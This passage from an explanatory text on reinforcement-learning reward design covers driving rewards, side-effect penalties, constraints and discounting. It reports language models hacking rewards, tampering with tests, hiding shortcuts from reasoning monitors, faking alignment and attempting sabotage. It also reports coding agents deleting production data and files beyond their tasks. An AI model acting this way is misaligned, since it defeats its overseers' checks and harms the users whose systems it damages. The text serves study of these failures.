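At that point there are five successful trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 55 kilometres per crash. The reward favours driving whenever crashes are less frequent than that.

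Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the nine published rewards. Even the strictest would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards hardly apply.

Some of the individual rewards weigh outcomes oddly. One gave 0.5 for overtaking and subtracted 10 for a collision, so 20 overtakings offset a crash. Another subtracted 50 for either a collision or running out of time. Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, for example to keep the car near the centre of its lane or discourage lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

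All eight research teams that explained their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. In a survey that Knox reports, 92% of 24 RL experts had designed their latest reward the same way. A reward tuned like this may suit only the algorithm and conditions it was tested with. In Knox's experiments, a reward that worked best in one training set-up could be inferior in another.

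A reasonable argument for light crash penalties is that a heavy one can teach an unskilled agent never to move, which prevents it from learning to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can decide on the true penalty at the outset, train with a smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the agent improves.

These were research projects, so the results do not describe the safety of commercial cars. The calculations also leave out discounting, though nearly all the papers used it in training. But the faults are in the stated objectives, and better algorithms would only pursue those objectives more effectively. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the field still paid too little attention to reward design, and that the same limitations affect the objective functions in conventional driving software built from separate modules.

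### Language models trained on flawed rewards

Developers of language models often reward a model when a program confirms its answer, for instance when its code passes tests. Passing is a proxy for writing code that works, and a model can sometimes pass by tampering with the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as the company scaled up RL training, though it calls this evidence anecdotal.

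Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research tested whether learning to hack rewards changes how a model behaves elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of hacking strategies, through synthetic documents or prompts, and trained it in real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack, and it also cooperated with malicious actors, pretended to share its trainers' aims and, when working as a coding agent, attempted sabotage, including of the study's own code. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of hacks, the experiment shows what rewarding cheating can lead to, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

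A later experiment at Anthropic found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. It is unclear from the two experiments how far the damage spreads, but in both, the model was rewarded for cheating.

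Released models now differ widely in how often they cheat. The start-up Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports much higher rates for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The low rates suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking, but an agent with a 4.1% rate and 100 opportunities to cheat each day would still cheat about four times a day.

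Developers can catch some cheating by reading a model's written reasoning, but training on that reasoning as well can backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

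If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those signs, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions. Clean-looking reasoning is a bad proxy for honest work, since a model can stop mentioning its shortcuts and keep taking them.

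OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models under enough pressure learned to hide their intent in their reasoning and still hacked substantially. His *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors.

Another approach is to train models to admit their shortcuts. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe an experiment in which the prompt contained a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, pointing to the wrong answer that would earn the reward. Standard models usually followed the cue and wrote a justification that concealed it. Models trained to acknowledge such cues almost always did so. This training makes reward hacking easier to catch, but developers still have to fix the flawed reward.

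### Learning the reward from people

If designers cannot write down what they want, they can try to infer it from what people do or choose. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, they look for a reward that would explain demonstrations, such as recordings of good drivers. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to demonstrate a behaviour than to write rules for it. A Bayesian version assigns a probability to each of a range of possible rewards, so the agent can allow for its uncertainty.

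Developers can also ask people to compare two outcomes. A common model of their answers is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where R is the reward that the algorithm is trying to learn. The larger the difference in reward, the more consistently people should choose A.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a fast taxi ride and 40% a gentle one. The model fits these preferences by making the reward for the fast ride higher than the reward for the gentle one by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An agent that maximises this reward then drives fast every time, and the 40% never get the ride they prefer. The designer can avoid this by letting the reward depend on the passenger. But this still leaves out pedestrians, and the algorithm learns nothing about their preferences unless someone asks them.

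Learned rewards also reproduce people's mistakes. An evaluator who defers to a professor's opinion teaches the agent to repeat it, and an agent that learns from its users' approval may have an incentive to change the users so that they approve more. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* produces several policies, each with a different balance between goals, so the weights don't have to be fixed in advance. Someone still has to choose a policy, but they can compare how the policies actually behave first.

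### Treating the written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* in 2017. The agent treats the reward that the designer wrote as a clue to the one they meant:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is high if, in the situations the designer had in mind, the written reward would have produced behaviour that scores well under the supposed true reward.

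For example, a designer develops a driving reward in a simulator where the roads are always dry, and includes no penalty for driving through floodwater. A standard agent that later meets a flooded road assigns the water no penalty and drives in. With inverse reward design, the agent considers that the true penalty might be 0, 10 or 500. All three would have led to the same driving in the simulator, so the designer's omission is not evidence that the true penalty is 0. If the agent plans cautiously, it allows for a penalty of 500 and takes another road.

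Inverse reward design depends on which possible reward functions the agent considers. If none of them gives any importance to the depth of the water, the agent has no reason to be cautious, and if too many do, it may refuse to cross even shallow water. Gilbert and colleagues object more fundamentally that such methods do not fully explore design choices as something people might contest. If the taxi company's goal is profit, inverse reward design can recover that goal, but the cars will still block the cycle lane.

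### Removing terms and consulting people

Designers can also test a reward with an *ablation study*, in which they remove one term, retrain the agent and compare its behaviour. If removing the term that rewards overtaking leaves trips just as quick and reduces crashes, the designer has good reason to leave it out. Such tests can reveal a term with too much influence, but not a missing term. Testing every combination of terms also takes many training runs, because a reward with five terms has 32 possible combinations.

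Gilbert and colleagues point out that more computing power would not settle the choice of reward, because several rewards may work technically while reflecting different ideas of the designer's job. For an agent that washes dishes, one designer might reward clean dishes and let the kitchen be reorganised around the machine, as happened with dishwashers. Another might teach the agent to wash up as a child would, leaving the kitchen as it is. An ablation study cannot determine which of these the household wants.

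Knox and colleagues' checks suggest a practical way to consult the people an agent affects, who can say which of two trips is worse without knowing anything about RL. A city considering driverless buses could ask residents to compare a late arrival with a hard stop, or ask what crash risk they would accept in return for more frequent service. The designer could then check whether the reward agrees with their answers. Knox and colleagues also propose using money as the unit of reward, which would make it easier for outsiders to see how the reward trades one outcome against another. Some people will object to putting a price on injury, though, and prefer a rule that no reward can outweigh.

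Consultation will not produce a single correct reward. Passengers may want speed while residents want quiet. If the designer decides by vote, the larger group wins even when the smaller one bears most of the danger. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward conforms to the interests of the people affected. A company can also consult people and then ignore them. But consultation still exposes disagreements that the designer would otherwise settle alone, perhaps without noticing.

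### The case for simply measuring better

Many of these failures come from poor measurement, and an engineer might argue that all of them do. On that view, a reward that counts arrivals instead of kilometres, and injuries as well as crashes, might be enough. A few sums would have exposed the flaw in the seven driving rewards that scored crashing above staying parked. Knox and colleagues also explain why a correct reward is safe to optimise. If saving fuel and avoiding collisions are both real goals with the right weights, trading one against the other can only improve the overall result, whereas optimising a proxy can make it worse.

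The designer has to choose the weights, because even a perfect record of every kilometre and every injury would not determine whether the penalty for a crash should be 1,000 or 1,000,000. Even measures that seem factual depend on how people act. California requires companies testing automated cars to report how many miles they drive per *disengagement*, which includes every time a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver who intervenes early makes this figure worse but may prevent collisions. Knox and colleagues suggest considering it together with miles per collision, which gives a somewhat clearer picture of safety.

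Better measures may also stop working once they become part of the reward. In Google's training run, the model's written reasoning revealed a smaller share of its hacks once training acted on that reasoning directly. *CoT Monitoring* warns that more capable agents may be better at finding exploits that are hard to monitor. Designers therefore have reason to keep some measurements out of the reward and use them only as checks. Gilbert and colleagues ask for documentation of such measurements.

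None of this helps when the reward already measures exactly what its owner wants. Even if the taxi company recorded its profit to the cent, its cars would still stop in the cycle lane.

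## Side effects and moral limits on actions

A taxi that stops in a cycle lane gets its passenger home but endangers a cyclist on the way. The danger is a *side effect*, a change to the environment that the reward neither encourages nor penalises. A side effect is different from a wrong goal, such as that of an agent that circles a roundabout all day to collect reward. Checking whether passengers arrive would reveal the wrong goal but not the danger to the cyclist.

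Designers cannot easily prevent side effects by adding penalties to the reward. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy, but penalising everything bad it might do along the way is hard. If a designer adds a penalty for cycle lanes but not for driveways, flower beds or fire hydrants, the agent will still drive over a flower bed to save a second.

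### Irreversible changes

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe reward design as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designer writes or corrects the reward, the agent optimises it, and the designer sees what went wrong. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the mistake affects only that round. If it breaks an expensive machine, the loss carries over into every later round, even after the reward is right.

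One test environment for side effects is a small grid in which a crate stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the crate but not pull it. The direct route pushes the crate into a corner, where the agent can't move it again, while a longer route leaves it movable. Suppose the direct route takes five steps and the longer one seven, the reward for arriving is 1, and the discount factor is 0.996, as in the experiments. The direct route is then worth 0.996⁴, or about 0.984, and the longer one 0.996⁶, or about 0.976. A standard agent takes the direct route because it is worth about 0.008 more. If the designer later rewards the agent for bringing the crate to the middle of the room, the agent can't earn that reward because the crate is stuck.

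### A penalty on impact

*Conservative Agency* proposes a remedy called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, R₁ to R_N, alongside the main one. For each of these, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could earn under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

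PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the fraction measures how much the action changes what the agent could achieve. The weight λ sets how much that change matters.

Suppose one auxiliary reward is for having the crate in the middle of the room and another is for standing by the door, and the agent can earn 10 under each if it does nothing. Pushing the crate into the corner cuts the crate value to 0, so the penalty is 10 out of 20. Pushing it aside cuts that value only to 9, so the penalty is 1 out of 20. With λ at 0.67, the weighted penalties are about 0.34 for the corner push and 0.03 for the gentler one. The difference far exceeds the 0.008 the agent gains by taking the direct route.

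The auxiliary rewards do not have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to protect the crate, because a stuck crate makes many goals harder to achieve. In the 2020 paper, they used a single random reward in larger environments, and the agent still avoided many side effects.

The effect of a penalty for side effects depends on the baseline, the situation with which the agent compares its action. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and has an incentive to stop them. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent can have an incentive to undo its own work. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would otherwise have broken,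 so the intact vase counts as an impact, and the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a *stepwise* baseline, which compares acting with not acting at each step, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once.

With this baseline and the ability to plan nine steps ahead, AUP had the best outcome in all five test grids. A standard agent failed three of them, and every variant that changed the baseline failed at least one. But doing nothing can cause harm. If a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and its controller does nothing, it will soon hit something. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) formulates AUP with a baseline action that the designer chooses, which for a car could be slowing to a stop.

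AUP measures changes in the agent's own options rather than harm. A taxi that blocks a cycle lane for a minute barely changes its options, so it incurs almost no penalty, even if a cyclist has to swerve into traffic. AUP also penalises gains in options, which Turner and colleagues chose deliberately because an agent could otherwise gain options by avoiding correction. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which describes a related penalty, notes that penalising every difference can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses alone. A large λ also stops the agent from doing its task. In the test grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other option, so an agent with λ above 1 never went there.

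### Limits on expected cost, and filters

Instead of pricing harm, a designer can cap it. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, each step has a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent solves

maximise J(π) subject to E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ] ≤ d

where d is the most expected cost the designer will accept. Take the driving agent from the last section, which could cover 50 kilometres in an hour with a 0.1% chance of a crash or 60 kilometres with a 0.5% chance. The designer now removes the crash penalty, keeps 1 point per kilometre, and caps the chance of a crash at 0.2% per hour. The best policy is to drive fast in a quarter of the hours, since 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.75 × 0.1% = 0.2%.

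The cap limits risk no matter how valuable the trips become. If the reward rose to 10 points per kilometre, an agent with a fixed crash penalty would take more risks, but the capped agent would not. However, the capped agent incurs no penalty for risk below the cap, so it takes as much as the cap allows. The cap also implies a crash penalty P of 2,500 points, the value at which fast and slow hours are equally good (60 − 0.005P = 50 − 0.001P). Because the cap applies to an average, the agent could meet it by driving dangerously in one neighbourhood and carefully everywhere else. To protect every neighbourhood, the designer has to write a separate constraint for each one.

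A filter checks every action the policy proposes and blocks those on a forbidden list, whatever reward they would bring. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) describes a film recommender that excludes certain films for under-age users. A filter can express an absolute prohibition, which a finite penalty can only approximate. But it cannot make an agent help anyone, and it gives no guidance when every available action is forbidden. It also depends on someone having listed the right actions to forbid, and *Conservative Agency* does not assume that designers can specify all the relevant constraints.

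### Learning from ordinary behaviour

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to spare designers that list. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people happen to be doing, and compare the agent's policy with a record of what people do in each state. The agent then receives an extra reward:

- −cₙD, if it favours an action more than people do and people almost never take that action
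- +cₚD, if it favours an action less than people do and people usually take it
- 0 otherwise

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and equals 0 when they match. The constants cₙ and cₚ set the weight of each kind of correction. Unlike the potential-based shaping in the last section, this extra reward is meant to change which policy is best.

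In one experiment, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. It receives a reward of 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The room also contains 16 babies, five of them crying, but the reward does not depend on what happens to them. All 48,620 shortest routes therefore earn the standard agent the same reward, including those that run over babies. With shaping, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the "people" in the data did.

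Wu and Lin simulated those people, though, generating their movements at random and having them follow the two rules about babies 95% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a rule already in the data, but not that real behaviour contains the right rules. If most drivers exceed the speed limit, shaping would teach a car to speed, and if few people report a colleague's fraud, it would teach an agent to avoid reporting it.

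### Uncertainty between moral theories

The methods so far assume that the designer knows what counts as wrong. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider a designer who is torn between theories. Each theory gets a *credence*, the designer's degree of belief in it, and scores every action. Their experiments use versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. In one version with five people on the track, the scores are:

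| Action | People harmed | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing someone as especially bad.

With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the weighted averages are −2.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so the agent diverts the trolley. But the scale of each theory's scores is arbitrary. Multiplying the deontological scores by 100 leaves that theory's ranking unchanged but changes the averages to −200.5, −51 and −2.5, so the agent does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want a theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of its scores.

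In *variance voting*, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ is the total score that theory expects to follow from the action, μᵢ is its average over the available actions, and σᵢ is the typical spread of its scores. In the table, both columns have a spread of about 1.7. Multiplying one column by 100 multiplies its spread by 100 as well, so the change cancels out and the agent still diverts the trolley.

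The alternative they tested, *Nash voting*, gives each theory the same budget of votes to spend strategically. In this dilemma, the theory with the higher credence always got its first choice, and the agent essentially never took the compromise of diverting the trolley. Variance voting found the compromise, but adding an option that neither theory would ever choose could change its decision. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that harmed 300 people, it widened the spread of the utilitarian scores, which weakened the utilitarian vote on everything else. In many cases the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that no deterministic voting method can avoid every such flaw without letting one theory dictate the outcome.

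Both methods can moderate a theory's extreme conclusions, but they cannot guarantee a right, because a theory that absolutely forbids an action can still be outvoted.

### Is maximising reward a form of utilitarianism?

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that RL brings a particular moral theory with it, whether or not the designer intends this:

1. An RL agent judges actions by the total reward it expects to follow.
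2. Reward is a non-moral signal that stands for what is good, as pleasure does for a hedonist.
3. Hedonistic act utilitarianism judges each act by the total good that follows, measured by such a signal.
4. So an RL agent reasons as a hedonistic act utilitarian does.

The argument is convincing about how an agent calculates, but not about what the calculation includes. Utilitarianism gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, while an agent maximises whatever reward its designer specified. A taxi agent that maximises its owner's profit does the same kind of calculation as a utilitarian, but leaves out a cyclist's welfare.

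In a Markov decision process, the best policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest expected remaining reward, so it never requires the agent to pass up a better act for the sake of a rule. For this reason, even though a policy is a rule, RL is not better compared with *rule utilitarianism*, which tells people to follow the rules that do the most good overall. Roff describes a similar point as a standard objection to rule utilitarianism, that following the best rules amounts to choosing the best act each time. Roff also claims that an RL agent's environment does not fundamentally change, which fits poorly with a method in which actions alter the state, but the argument does not need that claim.

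When gains and losses are added into a single sum, a large enough gain can make up for any loss, regardless of who gains and who loses. Duties and rights are supposed to prevent such trades.

### Writing duties and rights into the specification

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers and loses 100 for each lie it tells a customer. It will tell a lie if that lets it deliver 101 more parcels. The designer can raise the penalty, and in a finite environment some penalty is large enough that every policy with fewer expected lies scores higher than every policy with more. To find that penalty, the designer has to know the most reward the robot could gain by lying.

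Even with the right penalty, the robot minimises its lies rather than refusing to lie. If one lie today would prevent two next week, lying saves 100 points (leaving discounting aside). A cap on the expected number of lies can also favour lying now to prevent more lies later. Many people think that a duty not to lie forbids today's lie regardless of next week's, and of the methods above, only a filter can impose such a rule. People can also waive their rights. Walking through someone's garden is trespass without permission but harmless with it, so the agent has to observe whether the owner agreed.

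There are also duties that no ordinary reward can express, however the designer sets the numbers. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove this for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. One of their examples can be read as a duty to take turns. A household robot can help either Ann or Ben each morning and each evening, and each of them should get exactly one of the two turns. The state records only the time of day. Let u be the extra reward for helping Ben instead of Ann in the morning, and v the same for the evening:

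| Policy | Reward compared with always helping Ann |
|---|---|
| Always Ann | 0 |
| Ben in the morning, Ann in the evening | u |
| Ann in the morning, Ben in the evening | v |
| Always Ben | u + v |

Both fair policies earn more than always helping Ann only if u and v are positive. But then always helping Ben earns u + v, which is more than either fair policy earns, so no choice of u and v makes the fair policies the best ones.

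The natural reply is that the state records too little. If it also records whom the robot helped in the morning, the designer can give a reward of 1 in the evening for helping the other person. Similarly, if the state records a promise or a theft, the designer can penalise breaking the promise or keeping the stolen goods. The reply is correct, so rewards can express many duties that depend on the past.

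Recording the past makes the state large, though. Recording whether the robot has kept each of 20 promises takes 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. The robot also has to detect violations, which can be hard. For example, whether a false statement was a lie depends on what the speaker believed. Most importantly, even if the state records broken promises, the designer still has to choose whether to penalize them, limit them or prohibit them.

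Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a fully described environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When they ran it on random tasks in small environments, nearly every setting had some tasks that no reward could express. They also show that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. This limits the algorithm's use outside the laboratory, because a designer needs to know where the agent will work.

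### Methods and tests in the research literature

The review by Vishwanath and colleagues shows which of these options researchers choose. They analysed the few dozen relevant papers among 605 search results from before January 2024. They list 22 papers that change the reward and eight that change the policy. Thirteen papers use multi-objective RL, usually with ethics as an additional reward, while only three use constrained or safe RL. Most do not state which ethical theory they follow. Vishwanath and colleagues class a paper as deontological if it sets out norms and then optimises a function of them, so some of the papers they call deontological have the form that Roff calls utilitarian.

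The tests are mostly small and artificial. Many are grid worlds with forbidden squares, which the reviewers found hard to distinguish from ordinary safety problems. Two papers use a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is wrong. One team used a game in which agents must put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. The reviewers found only two moderately sophisticated simulations, one of electricity grids and one of financial markets. Research teams rarely shared a test, and they generally compared their methods with agents that had no ethics rather than with rival methods, so their results give little basis for choosing between methods.

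### Destructive actions by software agents

Coding agents, many of them trained partly by RL, now provide evidence from outside the laboratory. They work on real files with their users' permissions. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some of those companies could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

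Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent that was working in a test environment when it met a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it unasked. It deleted a storage volume using an access token with far broader permissions than the token's purpose required, and the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. Afterwards, the agent cited a written rule against destructive commands, as quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). But that rule named commands in git, a version-control tool, so a filter built from its exact words would not have blocked a deletion made through the cloud provider.

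In July 2026, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and live data. Ticong (2026), *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, includes accounts from three of them, one of whom said that the damage began after the agent had finished its task. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports the company's explanation that nearly all the cases occurred when users had given the model full access with no automatic review, and the model accidentally cleared the setting that records the location of the user's home folder.

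OpenAI had seen related behaviour before release. Its system card, quoted in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), gives a rate of destructive actions of 0.019% in internal simulations, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model's "assuming that actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". A reward that omits side effects encourages such an assumption, although none of these reports traces a deletion to a particular reward.

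Another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other locations on the disk.

In all three cases, the agent's command affected more than its task required, apparently because the agent misjudged what the command would reach. An impact penalty would not necessarily have prevented this, since an agent that expects to delete only a test volume calculates the penalty for that deletion alone. An agent can also knowingly break a rule if the penalty for doing so is too small. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis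 of its internal activity indicates it recognises them as transgressions at the time.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 76 of them the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files it should have archived. In 50 it understood the task but went too far. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was irreversible. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Public reports over-represent disasters, so these percentages do not show how often agents cause harm.

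Controlled tests can roughly estimate how often agents cause side effects. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measured what coding agents changed beyond their instructions while appearing to complete their tasks. In the worst results, agents modified unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management tasks and disturbed the wider software environment in 53% of system tasks. Tests that check only whether the task was completed do not detect these changes.

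Developers have responded with several of the methods above. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes RL training in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model was rewarded for leaving them alone. The reward therefore accounts for one known side effect. The product also runs by default in a sandbox that blocks edits outside the current project. Zhong and colleagues point out that a sandbox does not protect the files inside it, and that filters on the text of commands are unreliable because a command's effects depend on the circumstances.

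One way to limit side effects is to make an agent's actions reversible. The file system YoloFS holds every change in a temporary area until the user accepts it, and shows the agent what each command did. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted their users less. The method suits files because a computer can keep the old copy, but it cannot undo a password leak or a car collision.

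## Time horizons and delayed harm

A user can restore a deleted file if they notice the deletion in time, but other harms appear months after the action that caused them, when it is too late to undo them. There are three ways this delay can keep an agent from accounting for such harms.

Suppose an agent chooses a patient's pain relief each day. One option is an injection that brings relief worth 50 points today but causes kidney damage, a harm of 1,000 points, a year later. If the agent's horizon is 90 days, the damage isn't counted, however bad it is. If the horizon is long enough to include the damage, discounting may reduce the harm to less than 50 points. Even if the damage counts in full, the training algorithm may fail to connect it with the injection, because the patient has had many other treatments since. The problem of working out which earlier actions produced a later outcome is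 called *credit assignment*.

A longer horizon includes delayed harm from a treatment in the calculation, and a higher discount factor gives that harm more weight. Identifying which treatment caused the harm still requires evidence about cause and effect, which may be hard to get without experimenting on patients.

### A harm one year away

A harm that arrives after k steps has its size multiplied by γᵏ. With daily steps, the kidney damage therefore counts as

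1,000 × 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 25.5 if γ is 0.99

1,000 × 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 694 if γ is 0.999

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives the injection because the benefit of 50 is greater than the discounted harm of 25.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 withholds it. The preference switches at about 0.992, so reporting the discount factor to two decimal places may not be enough to show what the agent will do.

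The weight a discount factor gives to delayed harm depends on the length of a time step. A discount factor of 0.99 per month leaves 89% of a harm's weight after a year, while 0.99 per day leaves under 3%. If a designer switches from daily to hourly decisions and keeps the discount factor at 0.99, the agent's planning horizon shrinks from roughly 100 days to roughly 100 hours.

### Discounting as a moral weight

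Designers have technical reasons to keep the discount factor low. A high one makes the agent add up many uncertain future rewards, and Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *ABC'S of AI* that this can amplify noise and produce a policy that does not generalise. But smoother training is no reason to treat kidney damage as less serious because it happens next year.

Interpreting the discount factor γ as the chance that the interaction continues doesn't help either, because harm can outlast the interaction. If γ is 0.99 per day, the chance that a patient is still using a health app after a year is under 3%. That may be accurate for an app that most people soon delete, but kidney damage remains after the patient deletes it.

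*Pure time preference* means giving a benefit or harm less weight merely because it comes later, rather than because it may never happen. Frank Ramsey called the practice ethically indefensible in 1928. Economists such as Kenneth Arrow have replied that giving future people equal weight would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

Typical discount factors are poor moral weights because they discount the future much more steeply than the rates economists debate. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, and William Nordhaus, who thought this too low, used 1.5%. A discount factor of 0.99 per day reduces the weight of an outcome a year away by 97%, and even 0.999 reduces it by 31%. A patient may reasonably prefer relief today to healthy kidneys next year, but a discount factor chosen to stabilise training isn't based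 on that preference.

A designer can separate the two uses of the discount factor by training with whatever value works and then comparing the finished policies without discounting delayed harms. The injection then scores 50 − 1,000 = −950. Alternatively, the designer can subtract the 1,000 points on the day of the injection, so that even a short-sighted agent avoids it, but this works only if someone already knows that the injection damages kidneys.

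### When a longer horizon makes things worse

Gilbert and colleagues argue that whether a horizon is good or bad depends on the task. Reacting to a stop sign needs a short horizon, merging and overtaking need a longer one, and planning a route needs one longer still. In their driving example, too short a horizon wears out the brakes and puts other drivers on the defensive, while too long a horizon makes the car so slow that it can provoke road rage and cause accidents.

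A longer horizon can also give an agent a reason to change people's habits. Suppose a reminder from the video app annoys a user and reduces viewing by 10 minutes tonight, but builds a habit that adds one minute every evening afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, the discounted total of those later minutes is γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Only the agent with the higher discount factor sends the reminder. That agent would also get more reward by predicting which users will form the habit, so its developer has a reason to collect data on their sleep and daily routine. In the earlier example, a higher discount factor led the same app to prefer a calmer video, so whether a longer horizon helps the user depends on what the later rewards measure.

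### Tracing an outcome to a decision

Credit assignment can be hard in intensive care, for example in treating sepsis, a faulty immune response to infection that damages the body's organs. Sepsis was involved in 11 million deaths in 2017, almost a fifth of deaths worldwide, according to figures cited in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023). Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They adjust the doses for days and find out only later whether the patient survives. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes such outcomes as sparse, delayed and difficult to specify as rewards.

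If a doctor makes 18 decisions and has 25 options each time, there are about 10²⁵ possible courses of treatment. No set of records could compare them all. RL algorithms avoid the problem by estimating a value for each action in each state. A common method updates the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
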